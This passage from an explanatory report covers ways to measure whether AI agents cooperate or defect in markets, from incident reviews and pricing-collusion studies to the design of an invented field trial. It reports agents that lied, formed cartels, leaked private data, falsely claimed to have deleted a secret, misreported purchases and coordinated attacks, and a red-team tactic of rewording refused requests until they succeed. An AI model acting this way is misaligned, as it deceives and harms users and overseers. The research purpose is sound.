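Published accounts of the shop don't always agree. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* describes logs in which Luna repeatedly warned the dismissed worker over several months. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Luna only reassured people who came late, unless the two accounts cover different periods or employees. Entrepreneur reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000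 was left after five. The reported loss may in fact be the remaining balance. Researchers who want to use such a case need the original messages and financial records.

Agents have behaved very differently in a simulated version of the same business. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses Vending Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending machines. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic had trained it to withstand hostile agents and run businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out. The simulation used different models from the office shop and had rival agents instead of colleagues. Either difference might explain the contrast. An agent's generosity toward customers on Slack is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat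 a competitor.

### Agents with owners and strangers

Customers of the office shop could ask for discounts but had little access to anything else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a two-week study in February 2026 in which they encouraged twenty AI researchers to make six agents fail. The agents had memory, email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. The paper calls everyone else a non-owner.

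The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look plainly harmful, even when doing so didn't help the owner. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine. Another refused to give a non-owner its fictional owner's social security number, but later disclosed it along with other material.

Some agents damaged their owners' property or deceived people about what they had done. One agent had promised to keep a non-owner's secret. It disabled its own email program to get rid of the email containing the secret, and the owner had to reinstall the program. The agent claimed it had deleted the secret, but the owner could still see the message in the mailbox. The same agent had earlier named several researchers in a public post without their consent. When one of them complained, it made larger and larger concessions until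 it agreed to leave its owner's chat server. It abandoned this plan as soon as the owner intervened.

The agents could also harm outsiders. In a test shortly after the two weeks, an agent sent its whole mailing list a fabricated accusation against a named person.

Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents do not reliably represent whom they serve, whom they are merely talking to and what they owe each. In practice, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had written most recently, urgently or forcefully. If the three flatmates shared an agent like this, the most insistent one would probably choose the holiday.

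In other cases, the agents refused to forge an email's sender or alter a bank account number in stored messages, even after repeated attempts to persuade them. When a non-owner asked each of two agents running on the same model to move a file, one complied and the other refused, then warned the first. The first agent said it would be stricter in future, but the researchers couldn't find the new rule in its memory files. Testing only one of these agents would have given a misleading impression of the model.

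Shapira and colleagues tested whether serious failures could occur, which a single example can show. They didn't try to estimate failure rates or record every attempt that failed. They also gave the agents unusually wide access and let strangers write to them, against the advice of the software's developers. An owner who followed that advice might see far fewer failures.

Even a complete record would leave open what to count as one attempt. In one series of tests, an agent refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded each refused instruction until it complied. If an agent gives in to a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries n times succeeds at least once with probability

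1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 64 per cent. A developer could truthfully report that the agent resists 95 per cent of attempts, although most people who tried 20 times would succeed.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Someone who deals with one seller's agent can't easily tell whether several sellers' agents are keeping prices high together. Economists look for this kind of collusion by comparing whole markets.

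The best-known simulation is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates by trial and error how much each choice is worth in the long run. After each round, it updates its estimate:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation (the sellers' most recent prices), p is the price the program chose, π is the profit it made, and s′ is the new situation. The last term is the value of the best price p′ available in s′, discounted by δ. The learning rate α controls how much one round's result changes the estimate. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

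The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other. The second program lowered its price in response, and both later returned gradually to high prices. This response showed that each program had learned to make undercutting unprofitable for the other. High prices alone wouldn't have shown this, because programs that had failed to learn how to compete might also charge them. The retaliation resembles the policy in the bicycle sale of misleading anyone who has misled you.

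The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than a real company would tolerate. Language models may need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 agents pricing tasks in ordinary language, and the agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Their instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in the wording affected how high prices went. Anthropic's pricing game, in which agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices, had a similar result.

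*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied real petrol stations in Germany rather than invented markets. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Public data recorded the stations' prices, but not which stations had bought the software. The researchers therefore looked for structural breaks, sudden lasting changes in a statistical pattern. A station that suddenly began to change its prices more often and respond faster to rivals had probably adopted the software. Most of the breaks occurred around the time it became widely available, which supports this inference.

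A simple comparison of adopters with other stations would still be misleading, because a station might buy the software in response to changes in its local market. Assad and colleagues therefore used the decisions of the brands' headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that affects a station's margins only by affecting whether it adopts the software. If a brand introduces the software widely, each of its stations is more likely to get it, whatever is happening locally. The researchers estimated the effect from the variation in adoption that came from these decisions.

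In a 2020 working paper, Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only for stations with local competitors.

| Stations that adopted the software | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| **Neither** | baseline |
| **One** | no change |
| **Both** | +28% |

The two-station markets are the most informative. If the software raised profits only by forecasting demand better, a single adopter should earn more, and so should a station with no rivals, but neither did. Margins rose only when both competitors had the software, which suggests that it weakened competition between them. Each pair of stations is like a small market with a saturation of 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Anyone who studied only the pairs with one adopter would have concluded that the software did not harm drivers.

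The 28 per cent is a rise in the margin, not in the price at the pump. If a station earns a margin of 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, the rise adds about 2 cents, or 1.5 per cent of the price. Fiercer competition could explain the matching prices in Anthropic's game, but it can't easily explain a wider gap between price and cost.

The instrument fails if a brand's headquarters made other changes when it introduced the software. The stations without rivals help rule out some of these changes, since a cheaper supply contract would have raised their margins too. But if headquarters also told its stations to stop fighting price wars, only those with competitors would be affected, which is the pattern the researchers found. They also had to infer adoption from how stations set prices, and some stations may have changed their pricing for other reasons.

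Higher margins don't prove that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, either. If software matches every price cut within minutes, a station that lowers its price gains few customers before its rival does the same. Both may then keep prices high without either having learned a strategy like those in the simulations. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, consider another possibility, that competing stations could coordinate through a shared software supplier. The researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

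The simulations show that programs can learn to keep prices high without any instruction to collude. Margins also rose in real German petrol markets where competing stations had adopted software, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how that software worked, so the mechanism may be different. Together, these findings are stronger evidence than either would be alone, but they don't show how much language-model agents would raise prices, particularly where buyers also have agents and can bargain.

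### Matched shoppers

A marketplace may not want outsiders to know how its agent treats different customers. Outsiders can find out by sending pairs of test shoppers who differ in only one respect and comparing the offers they receive.

Economists used this method on human sellers long before AI agents existed. *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (Ayres and Siegelman, 1995) reports more than 300 paired tests at car dealerships. All the testers followed the same bargaining script, but dealers quoted lower prices to white men than to women or black testers.

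A similar test of a selling agent could have two people ask about the same bicycle at the same time. One would write fluently and the other like someone still learning the language, but both would follow the same rules about when to make an offer and when to leave. Testers should swap the roles at random, so that they don't mistake the effect of a difference between the two people or their accounts for discrimination by the agent.

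Two identical shoppers may get different offers, because a language model's replies vary from one conversation to the next. Suppose the agent's final price for the same bicycle has a standard deviation of €12. The difference between two independent conversations then has a standard deviation of about €17. With 100 pairs, the average difference has a margin of error of about €3.30, which is small enough to detect a €5 penalty for less fluent buyers. A single pair with a €20 difference would be very weak evidence of such a penalty. Testers can measure the random variation by including pairs in which both shoppers write the same way.

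Some audits instead ask volunteers to look up the same item at the same moment and report the price. This can show that people get different prices, but not why. The marketplace may be using personal data, or it may be running a randomised price test, as Airbnb did with its guest fees. Repeating the comparison with many different items can help to distinguish the two. If the same volunteers keep getting high prices, the system is probably responding to something about them or their accounts. Random assignment is more likely if the high prices fall on different people each time. Volunteers tend to be people who already suspect unfair prices, so their average offer may not be typical.

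Journalists have tried out agents less formally. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a request backed by a fake official letter. But it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't, then ordered everything the night before the event. These findings are useful for judging the agent's reliability, but the journalists didn't send matched requests, so the test can't show whether it treated some journalists better than others.

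Matched shoppers can't detect bad treatment that everyone receives. If all the selling agents in a town keep bicycle prices €40 too high, both shoppers will get the same inflated offer and the audit will show no difference between them. Test shoppers who never buy can't find out whether the agent keeps its promises after a sale. If they make serious offers, they may push up the price for a real buyer or cause a seller to turn someone else away. The agent may also recognise a strange script as a test and behave differently.

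### Usage logs

A company that runs an agent already has records of the agent's dealings with ordinary users. Reading them raises privacy problems, because people tell their agents about debts, illnesses and quarrels. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without having employees read them individually. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a description of each group. The system removes groups that are too small and checks the descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

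A marketplace could use this method to learn what sellers ask their agents to do, including how often they ask them to hide a fault. Unlike a survey, the logs record what people ask for when they want to sell something. But the method removes small groups to protect privacy, which can also hide rare misconduct. If only six sellers' agents invent a rival bidder, the analysts may never see a group for that behavior.

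Testers who already know what they are looking for can have a model check every conversation for it, as Williams and colleagues did in ChatGPT. Grading errors matter greatly if the conduct is rare. Suppose agents lie in 1 per cent of 100,000 sales, and a grader detects 90 per cent of the lies but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest sales. It will flag 900 dishonest sales and 1,980 honest ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged sales contain a lie, and the apparent rate of lying is 2.88 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

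If testers know how often the grader makes each kind of error, they can correct the total:

r = (m − f)/(h − f)

Here r is the true rate, m is the share of sales that the grader flags, f is the share of honest sales that it wrongly flags, and h is the share of dishonest sales that it detects. In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) gives 0.01, or 1 per cent, which is the correct rate. But the result is very sensitive to f. If testers believed that f was 2.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, they would estimate a rate of about 0.4 per cent. To measure f well enough, people have to check a large random sample of sales that includes many the grader didn't flag.

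Logs also contain only what passed through the system. If an agent writes that the bicycle runs perfectly, the log can show whether the seller had told the agent that the gears slip, but not whether they actually do. If the buyer uses another company's agent, neither company can see both users' private instructions. Because companies own the logs, outsiders usually have to trust the companies' choice of what to publish.

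### Incidents without a denominator

Severe failures often become public through incident reports instead. Anderson's review examines three incidents involving several agents. A group of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Claude Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. A hacking group divided an espionage campaign among Claude agents so that each part looked harmless.

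These cases show that agents can coordinate without permission, and that checking agents one at a time can miss harm done by a group. Anderson also argues that failures may be highly correlated, because agents copy one another or respond the same way to something in a shared environment. Some of the OpenAI agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

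The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary use. Two of the three happened during tests, and in one of those OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring and used models that refused fewer cyber requests. Anderson acknowledges that some of the argument is speculative. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued only the modest goal of getting answers to their test, which doesn't fit the review's claim that rogue groups of agents will tend toward more ambitious goals.

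Three incidents also can't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody has counted the occasions on which it could have happened. The number of incidents that become public is roughly

C = N × r × d,

where N is the number of occasions, r is the rate of misconduct per occasion and d is the chance that someone detects and reports it. If C doubles in a year, agents may be behaving worse, but people may also be using them twice as much or looking more carefully. The next table compares two invented selling agents.

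| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| **Reported lies** | 40 | 10 |
| **Reported lies per million sales** | 20 | 200 |
| **Share of lies that anyone reports** | 1% | 50% |
| **Actual lies per million sales** | 2,000 | 400 |

Agent A's true rate of lying is five times Agent B's, but A's customers rarely discover a lie. So although A has more reports in total, B has ten times as many per sale. Agents may therefore appear less honest in a marketplace that makes complaints easy and inspects bicycles than in one that does neither.

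A lack of reports doesn't prove safety, even if people looked carefully. If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen sales and find no lies, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a rate that high would produce no cases in 300 about one time in twenty. When inspectors find no lies, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of sales checked. Nobody can calculate that limit without a record of how many sales were checked.

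To estimate how often groups of agents start attacks like the one on Hugging Face, researchers would need to know how many similar groups had the same opportunity and didn't take it. Even if they knew what share of the agents in OpenAI's test joined that attack, that share wouldn't be the chance that any OpenAI agent will attack a company. The agents also influenced one another, so they provide much less information than the same number of agents in separate tests would.

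The choice of denominator can change the result as much as the count does. Suppose a marketplace's agents handle 10,000 bicycle sales and hide a known fault in 100 of them, or 1 per cent. If only 500 of the sellers had told their agents about a fault, the agents hid it in 20 per cent of the cases where they could have. The marketplace can find those 500 only by checking what all 10,000 sellers told their agents.

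## Designing a field test of cooperation and defection

A planned trial can record from the start which sellers have a fault to hide. A marketplace often can't work this out from its logs afterwards. The example here is an invented resale service in 134 towns where every user has an agent. All the agents run on Model A, and the service is deciding whether to switch to Model B. The figures are also invented, but a real trial would follow the same steps and use the same arithmetic.

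### The question and the effect

The service wants to measure the total effect of the switch, which is how much the share of deals with a defection would change if every agent in a town ran on Model B instead of Model A for six weeks.

A deal begins when two agents agree on a price, whether or not the goods later change hands. If the service counted only completed sales, it would lose the cases where an agent broke its word and the sale fell through. A deal contains a defection if either agent does any of the following:

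- breaks a commitment
- makes a false statement that it had the information to avoid
- says nothing about a fault its user had mentioned
- holds delivery slots it doesn't need

Silence about a fault counts because the service's rules require sellers to disclose known faults. High opening prices and slow concessions don't count.

The share of deals that contain a defection can stay the same while the number of people harmed changes. Suppose Model A closes 50 deals per 100 listings and 5 contain a defection, while Model B closes 80 and 8 contain one. Both have a defection rate of 10 per cent, but Model B has 60 per cent more defections. The service therefore also reports defections per 100 listings.

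### Moments when defection pays

Many deals give an agent no reason to defect, so a low overall defection rate may only mean that temptation was rare. The service therefore tracks three situations where temptation arises in ordinary use. Testers could instead send in fake buyers with tempting offers, but these would waste sellers' time and might look like a test to the agent.

Sometimes a better offer arrives after two agents have agreed on a deal. For example, they agree on €200 for a bicycle on Monday, with the handover on Thursday, and on Tuesday someone else offers €230. The seller's agent can gain €30 for its user by inventing a reason to cancel. The logs record when each offer arrived, so the service can divide the number of broken agreements by the number of deals that attracted a better offer. It should also divide by the total number of deals, because a model that takes a listing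 down as soon as it agrees on a price will attract fewer better offers, and the first rate doesn't reflect that.

Some sellers know of a fault that a photograph doesn't show, such as gears that slip under load. Users in each town also share a delivery van with 30 slots on Saturdays. Agents can cancel a booking free of charge until Friday evening, which gives them the same reason to hoard slots as at the tennis club.

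If these situations are rare, the service can include more bicycles and washing machines and fewer books. It then has to reweight the results before applying them to all its sales.

### Recording what users want

Before trading starts, each user fills in a form that no agent or other user can see. Sellers give the lowest price they would accept, any known faults and any deadline. Buyers give the highest price they would pay and what they need. The agent's notes can't replace the form, because an agent that misunderstood its user would look successful when judged by its own notes.

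Sellers may not want to reveal their true lowest price. The service can give them a reason to do so with a method that the economists Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Before the agent starts, the service picks one listing in 50 at random. It draws a random price for each of these listings and buys the item at that price if it is at least the seller's stated minimum.

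If the bicycle is worth €140 to its owner, she does best by writing €140. If she writes €160 and the service draws a price of €150, she misses a gain of €10. If she writes €120 and it draws €130, she has to sell at a loss of €10. Buyers' limits are harder to check, because the service has no second bicycle to sell them. Estimates of the surplus will therefore depend partly on limits that buyers stated with no money at stake.

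The form could also change the behaviour it is supposed to record. A seller who has just written down a fault may be more likely to mention it to her agent. The service can leave out the question about faults for a random tenth of sellers and check whether they mention faults to their agents less often.

### Assigning the models

The service randomises whole towns, because agents in a town bargain with one another and compete for the same van. It pairs towns of similar size and complaint rate, then tosses a coin to decide which town in each pair gets Model B. The agents' instructions, tools and memory are the same in every town.

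In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) similarly compared two models on 100 live shopping, travel and service websites. One was trained on sales conversations and the other was general-purpose. Both used the same interface, instructions, tools and filters, and returning visitors always got the same model. Tannenbaum reports that the sales model converted 21.6 per cent more of the visitors who chatted with it. His company sells that model, so the result needs independent confirmation. The trial also randomised individual visitors, which suits a shop with plenty of stock better than a market where users compete for the same item, such as a single second-hand bicycle.

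Giving both models identical instructions can be unfair to Model B if the service has spent two years adjusting those instructions to Model A. A service that plans to rewrite the instructions when it switches models should test Model B with the new ones, but the trial will then measure the combined effect of changing the model and the instructions.

Before the trial, the service runs an A/A test, in which both groups of towns use Model A. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests an error in the assignment or the records. Tannenbaum reports that 98 of the 100 websites passed such a test.

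### Blinding and the analysis plan

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which group a case belongs to. Users know that the service is comparing two versions but not which one they have, because they might supervise a model more closely if they knew it was new. The staff who settle complaints don't know either, because their decisions affect the results. People who code the transcripts see neither the model's name nor the town's, and the analyst sees the groups labeled only as X and Y. The agents are not told about the trial, because knowing about it could change their conduct.

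Blinding can fail if the models write in recognisable styles, so the service asks coders to guess which model wrote each transcript. If they guess right much more than half the time, their expectations about the models may have influenced their coding.

Before anyone sees the results, the service writes an analysis plan with one main outcome, the share of deals with a defection. The analysis adjusts for the fact that deals within a town tend to be alike. Anthropic made a similar adjustment in Project Deal for multiple results from the same person. Every deal counts toward the model that the service assigned to the town, even if the user took over from the agent halfway through.

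If the models were identical, testing seven independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level would give the service about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The plan therefore sets a stricter threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.008, for each of the six outcomes besides the main one. It also has to cover missing records, because if buyers who feel cheated stop answering messages, leaving out their deals will make the agents look more honest than they are.

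### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| **Surplus realised** | Users' total gains, minus costs from deceit or delay, divided by the largest total gain possible |
| **Division of surplus** | The seller's gain divided by both users' gains |
| **Promises kept** | Promises kept divided by promises that fell due |
| **False statements** | Deals in which an agent contradicted what it knew, divided by all deals |
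| **Private facts leaked** | Agents that revealed a protected fact, divided by agents that held one |
| **Accuracy of reports** | Reports to users that match the records, divided by all reports |
| **Harm to outsiders** | Van slots wasted while others waited, and any rise in prices from agreements between sellers' agents |

In the bicycle sale, if the seller's agent hides the fault in the gears, the seller gains €80 and the buyer gains €20 after paying for the repair visit. The realised surplus is €100, or 83 per cent of the possible €120, and the seller gets 80 per cent of that €100.

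An agent's average share of the available surplus can hide why it did badly. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split this share into two factors: how often the agent closes a deal when one is possible, and how much of the surplus it gets when it does. An agent that closes 90 per cent of possible deals and gets half the surplus scores 45 per cent, as does one that closes 60 per cent and gets three quarters. They also count agreements where no price could satisfy both sides, which should never happen. The leading models they tested closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much surplus they got.

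In the resale trial, both agents in a deal run on the same model, so when the model wins a larger share for one user, it leaves the other with less. The average split shows whether the model favours sellers or buyers, and the spread shows whether it leaves some users with almost nothing. The service should also record who made the first offer. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, the seller always opened with a price above the buyer's limit, and all four models tested as buyers ended up with almost none of the surplus.

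Microsoft also scored how carefully agents negotiated, by comparing each action with what a simple, competent policy would have done. GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor result in 95 per cent of purchases. The other three models bargained diligently in roughly 90 per cent of purchases and still got poor results. A service would need different fixes for careless bargaining and for diligent bargaining that fails, and it couldn't tell the two apart from prices alone.

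Coders count promises by listing who promised what and by when. "I'll hold it until Thursday" is a promise, but the service needs to set a rule before the trial for whether statements like "I should be able to hold it" count. A promise doesn't count as broken if the buyer releases the seller from it. The service should also report the number of promises per deal, because a model can raise its score by promising less.

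Coders check each factual claim against the seller's form, the agent's instructions, the logs and an inspection at the handover. If an agent says another buyer is interested, the log of enquiries shows whether that was true. Coders separately count false statements that an agent repeated in good faith and claims that nobody can verify.

Some leaks are easy to detect automatically. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) gives its simulated users fictional personal details, called canaries, such as US Social Security numbers beginning with 9, which the authorities never issue. The resale service could give each agent a unique, worthless account code and search for it in outgoing messages. Graders have to look for leaks that this search would miss, such as an agent telling a buyer that its user "has to sell before she moves on Friday".

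Graders check an agent's reports to its user against the messages between the agents. Pan and colleagues count a report as inaccurate if it contradicts those messages or omits an important alternative. In one of their negotiations, a grader who looked only at the price would have missed that an agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

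The service measures harm to outsiders across each whole town, because the harm can't be seen in any single deal. It counts van slots that went unused while other users were waiting, and compares prices for similar goods in Model A and Model B towns. Higher prices in Model B towns might only mean that sellers there had better bicycles, so investigators look for agreements between the sellers' agents.

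Satisfaction ratings can't replace any of these measures. The seller who got €80 because her agent lied will probably rate it highly, and the buyer may too, until the gears slip. Users also learn about the negotiation mostly from the agent, so a false report can raise the agent's rating. In Project Deal, the ratings didn't reliably show which users had the weaker model. Ratings can still show whether people found the service pleasant or want to use it again.

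### Checking the model that grades the deals

People can't read every message in thousands of deals, so the service has a language model judge them. The service first needs to know how often this judge is wrong. At least two trained coders label a sample independently, without knowing the judge's verdicts or what the service hopes to find, and settle their disagreements by a written rule. The service then compares their labels with the judge's. Here is an invented result for 400 deals.

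| | Judge finds a defection | Judge finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **Coders find a defection** | 90 | 10 |
| **Coders find none** | 6 | 294 |

The judge detects 90 per cent of defections and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest deals. These two rates are more informative than overall agreement. If 10 per cent of deals contain a defection, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the coders 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, so that judge would score 0.

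*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports a kappa of 0.978 between its judge and a human coder on 720 cases. The coder was one of the study's authors, who couldn't see the judge's labels but knew the hypotheses. The paper acknowledges that this could have biased the coding. The study also tested a judge from another company.

Judges can differ widely in accuracy. Pan and colleagues compared four candidates on 229 labelled turns and found turn-level F1 scores from 0.156 to 0.898. They chose the best one, but it comes from the same family as two of the agents it graded, and a judge may favour text from models like itself. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 2 of 49 studies had tested for this bias. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that judges also tend to accept invalid answers, so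 a judge in the resale trial may be more likely to miss a lie than to flag an honest statement as one.

The service should measure the judge's errors separately for each model. Suppose both models defect in 10 per cent of deals and the judge catches 90 per cent of those defections, but it wrongly flags 2 per cent of Model A's honest deals and 5 per cent of Model B's. It would then flag 10.8 per cent of all deals with Model A and 13.5 per cent with Model B, a difference caused entirely by the judge's errors.

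The correction for grading errors in usage logs also works here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the judge. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate r is

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² h(1 − h)/n₁] / (h − f)².

The judge flags a share m of n deals. It wrongly flags a share f of the n₀ deals that coders labelled honest, and detects a share h of the n₁ that they labelled as defections. With the 400 labels above, 1,340 deals per model and an allowance for similarity within towns, a defection rate of 10 per cent, after correction for these errors, has a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate f contributes about a quarter of the variance, and uncertainty about the detection rate h about a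 twentieth. When defection is rare, coders should therefore spend most of their time on honest deals.

Lee and colleagues show that this correction remains unbiased even if the labelled sample has a different mix of cases from the trial. The service can therefore include extra defections in the sample, for example by labelling more deals that led to complaints, as long as the judge is no more likely to detect these defections than others. It shouldn't select deals because the judge flagged them, since that would leave out defections the judge missed.

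### How many deals the trial needs

Suppose that agents defect in 10 per cent of deals with Model A, and the service wants to detect a rise to 15 per cent with Model B. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the models are equal, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If deals were independent, the number needed for each model would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.10)²,

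or about 680. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

Deals in one town aren't independent, because they share buyers, habits and a van. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between towns. If ρ is 0.05 and the average defection rate is 10 per cent, the towns' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With m deals in each town, the service has to multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 deals per town and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the service needs about 1,330 deals per model, from 67 towns. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* works through an example with the same group size and correlation.

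| Situation | Deals per model | Towns per model |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent deals** | 680 | – |
| **20 deals per town** | 1,330 | 67 |
| **100 deals per town** | 4,060 | 41 |
| **20 deals per town on average, uneven sizes** | 1,580 | 79 |
| **20 deals per town, imperfect judge** | 1,780 | 89 |

Adding more deals from the same towns helps less and less, and even with unlimited deals, the service would need about 35 towns for each model. Uneven town sizes also raise the requirement. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a stroke study, accounts for uneven group sizes with a formula by Kerry and Bland, which replaces m in the design effect with m(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of group sizes divided by their mean. The table assumes that c is 0.6.

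The last row uses the judge that detects 90 per cent of defections and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest deals. It would flag 10.8 per cent of deals with Model A and 15.2 per cent with Model B, and this smaller difference is harder to detect. The service has only 67 towns for each model, which is too few. About 57 towns per model would be enough if people checked every flagged deal to remove false alarms and the trial ran for twelve weeks instead of six.

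A trial of this size can't measure very rare failures, such as an agent revealing its user's bank details. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent deals is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so if no cases are seen, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99 per cent the limit is about 4.6/n.

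If the service finds no leaked bank details in 1,340 deals with Model B, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.22 per cent on the leak rate. With the same design effect, those deals carry as much information as 687 independent ones, which raises the limit to 0.44 per cent. If the search also finds only 60 per cent of leaks, the limit rises to 0.73 per cent. In a service with a million deals a year, that limit would allow up to 7,300 leaks a year.

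### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

People without an account can also answer a listing, so some buyers write to the seller's agent themselves. They may behave differently if they know they are writing to a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this with 698 people in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (2019). Each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a person or a learning algorithm. The experimenters told them, truthfully or falsely, which kind of partner they had.

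People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the algorithm and 41 per cent with other people. But they cooperated about 10 percentage points less when told that the algorithm was a machine, which cancelled its advantage over human partners. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference. As people defected more, the algorithm's expected payoff fell, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

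A field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues (2019), which Tannenbaum cites, found a much larger effect, with disclosure of the chatbot before the conversation reducing purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Both studies predate today's language models, and people may now be more used to dealing with machines. The resale service shouldn't assume an effect of either size, but it needs to use the same notice with both models. Otherwise, it could mistake people's reaction to the notice for a difference between the models.

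The service can study disclosure without deceiving anyone by comparing two true notices. Half of the outside buyers, chosen at random, read that an AI agent is writing for the seller. The other half also read that the seller will approve any deal, which is true for both groups. The service compares the share of buyers in each group who collect and pay for the item as agreed. If the longer notice raises that share, some buyers were probably taking promises to an agent less seriously. The experiment can't show how buyers would act if they thought the agent was human. Nature Middle East (2019) quotes the researcher Brent Mittelstadt's hope that people will have a right to know in most situations whether they are dealing with an AI.

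### Increasing exposure in stages

The trial in 134 towns shouldn't be Model B's first contact with users. The service begins with replay, in which Model B writes the next message in recorded negotiations. If it leaks no payment details in 3,000 independent cases, the upper limit on the chance of such a leak in a single reply is about 0.1 per cent. Replay can't show how the counterparty would have responded to Model B's message.

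In the next stage, silent running, employees negotiate for volunteers in a few towns while Model B drafts a reply to each message. Nobody sends the drafts, and the employees can't see them. The judge grades the drafts and the employees' messages by the same rules, so the service can compare Model B with humans. A defection rate of 10 per cent for Model B would be more worrying if the employees' rate were 2 per cent than if it were 12 per cent. The drafts can't show how Model B handles the consequences of its own promises, because the employee made all the earlier moves.

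Model B can then send messages under supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day experiment with this arrangement at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in August 2024. The experiment included 647 customer service workers and covered 680,676 chats. Workers in the treatment group supervised an agent on suitable chats and handled the rest themselves. The paper reports that Alibaba began giving the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended. This left no untreated group for detecting slower effects, so the resale service should keep some towns on Model A for longer.

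Next, in ten towns, the service lets Model B sell only items worth up to €50, has users approve every deal, and refunds losses. With 20 deals per town, users can lose at most €10,000 worth of goods or payments in total. The results will be more reliable for finding serious failures than for predicting the normal defection rate, because an agent may behave differently when a sale is worth €500.

The randomised trial comes next, with rules for stopping it early. One confirmed leak of bank details suspends Model B everywhere until the service finds the cause. The service also stops the trial if it confirms 20 or more ordinary defections in the first 100 deals with Model B (20 deals in each of five towns). If deals in a town are correlated as above, the chance of stopping under this rule is about 2 per cent when the true defection rate is 10 per cent, and about 80 per cent when the true rate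 is 25 per cent.

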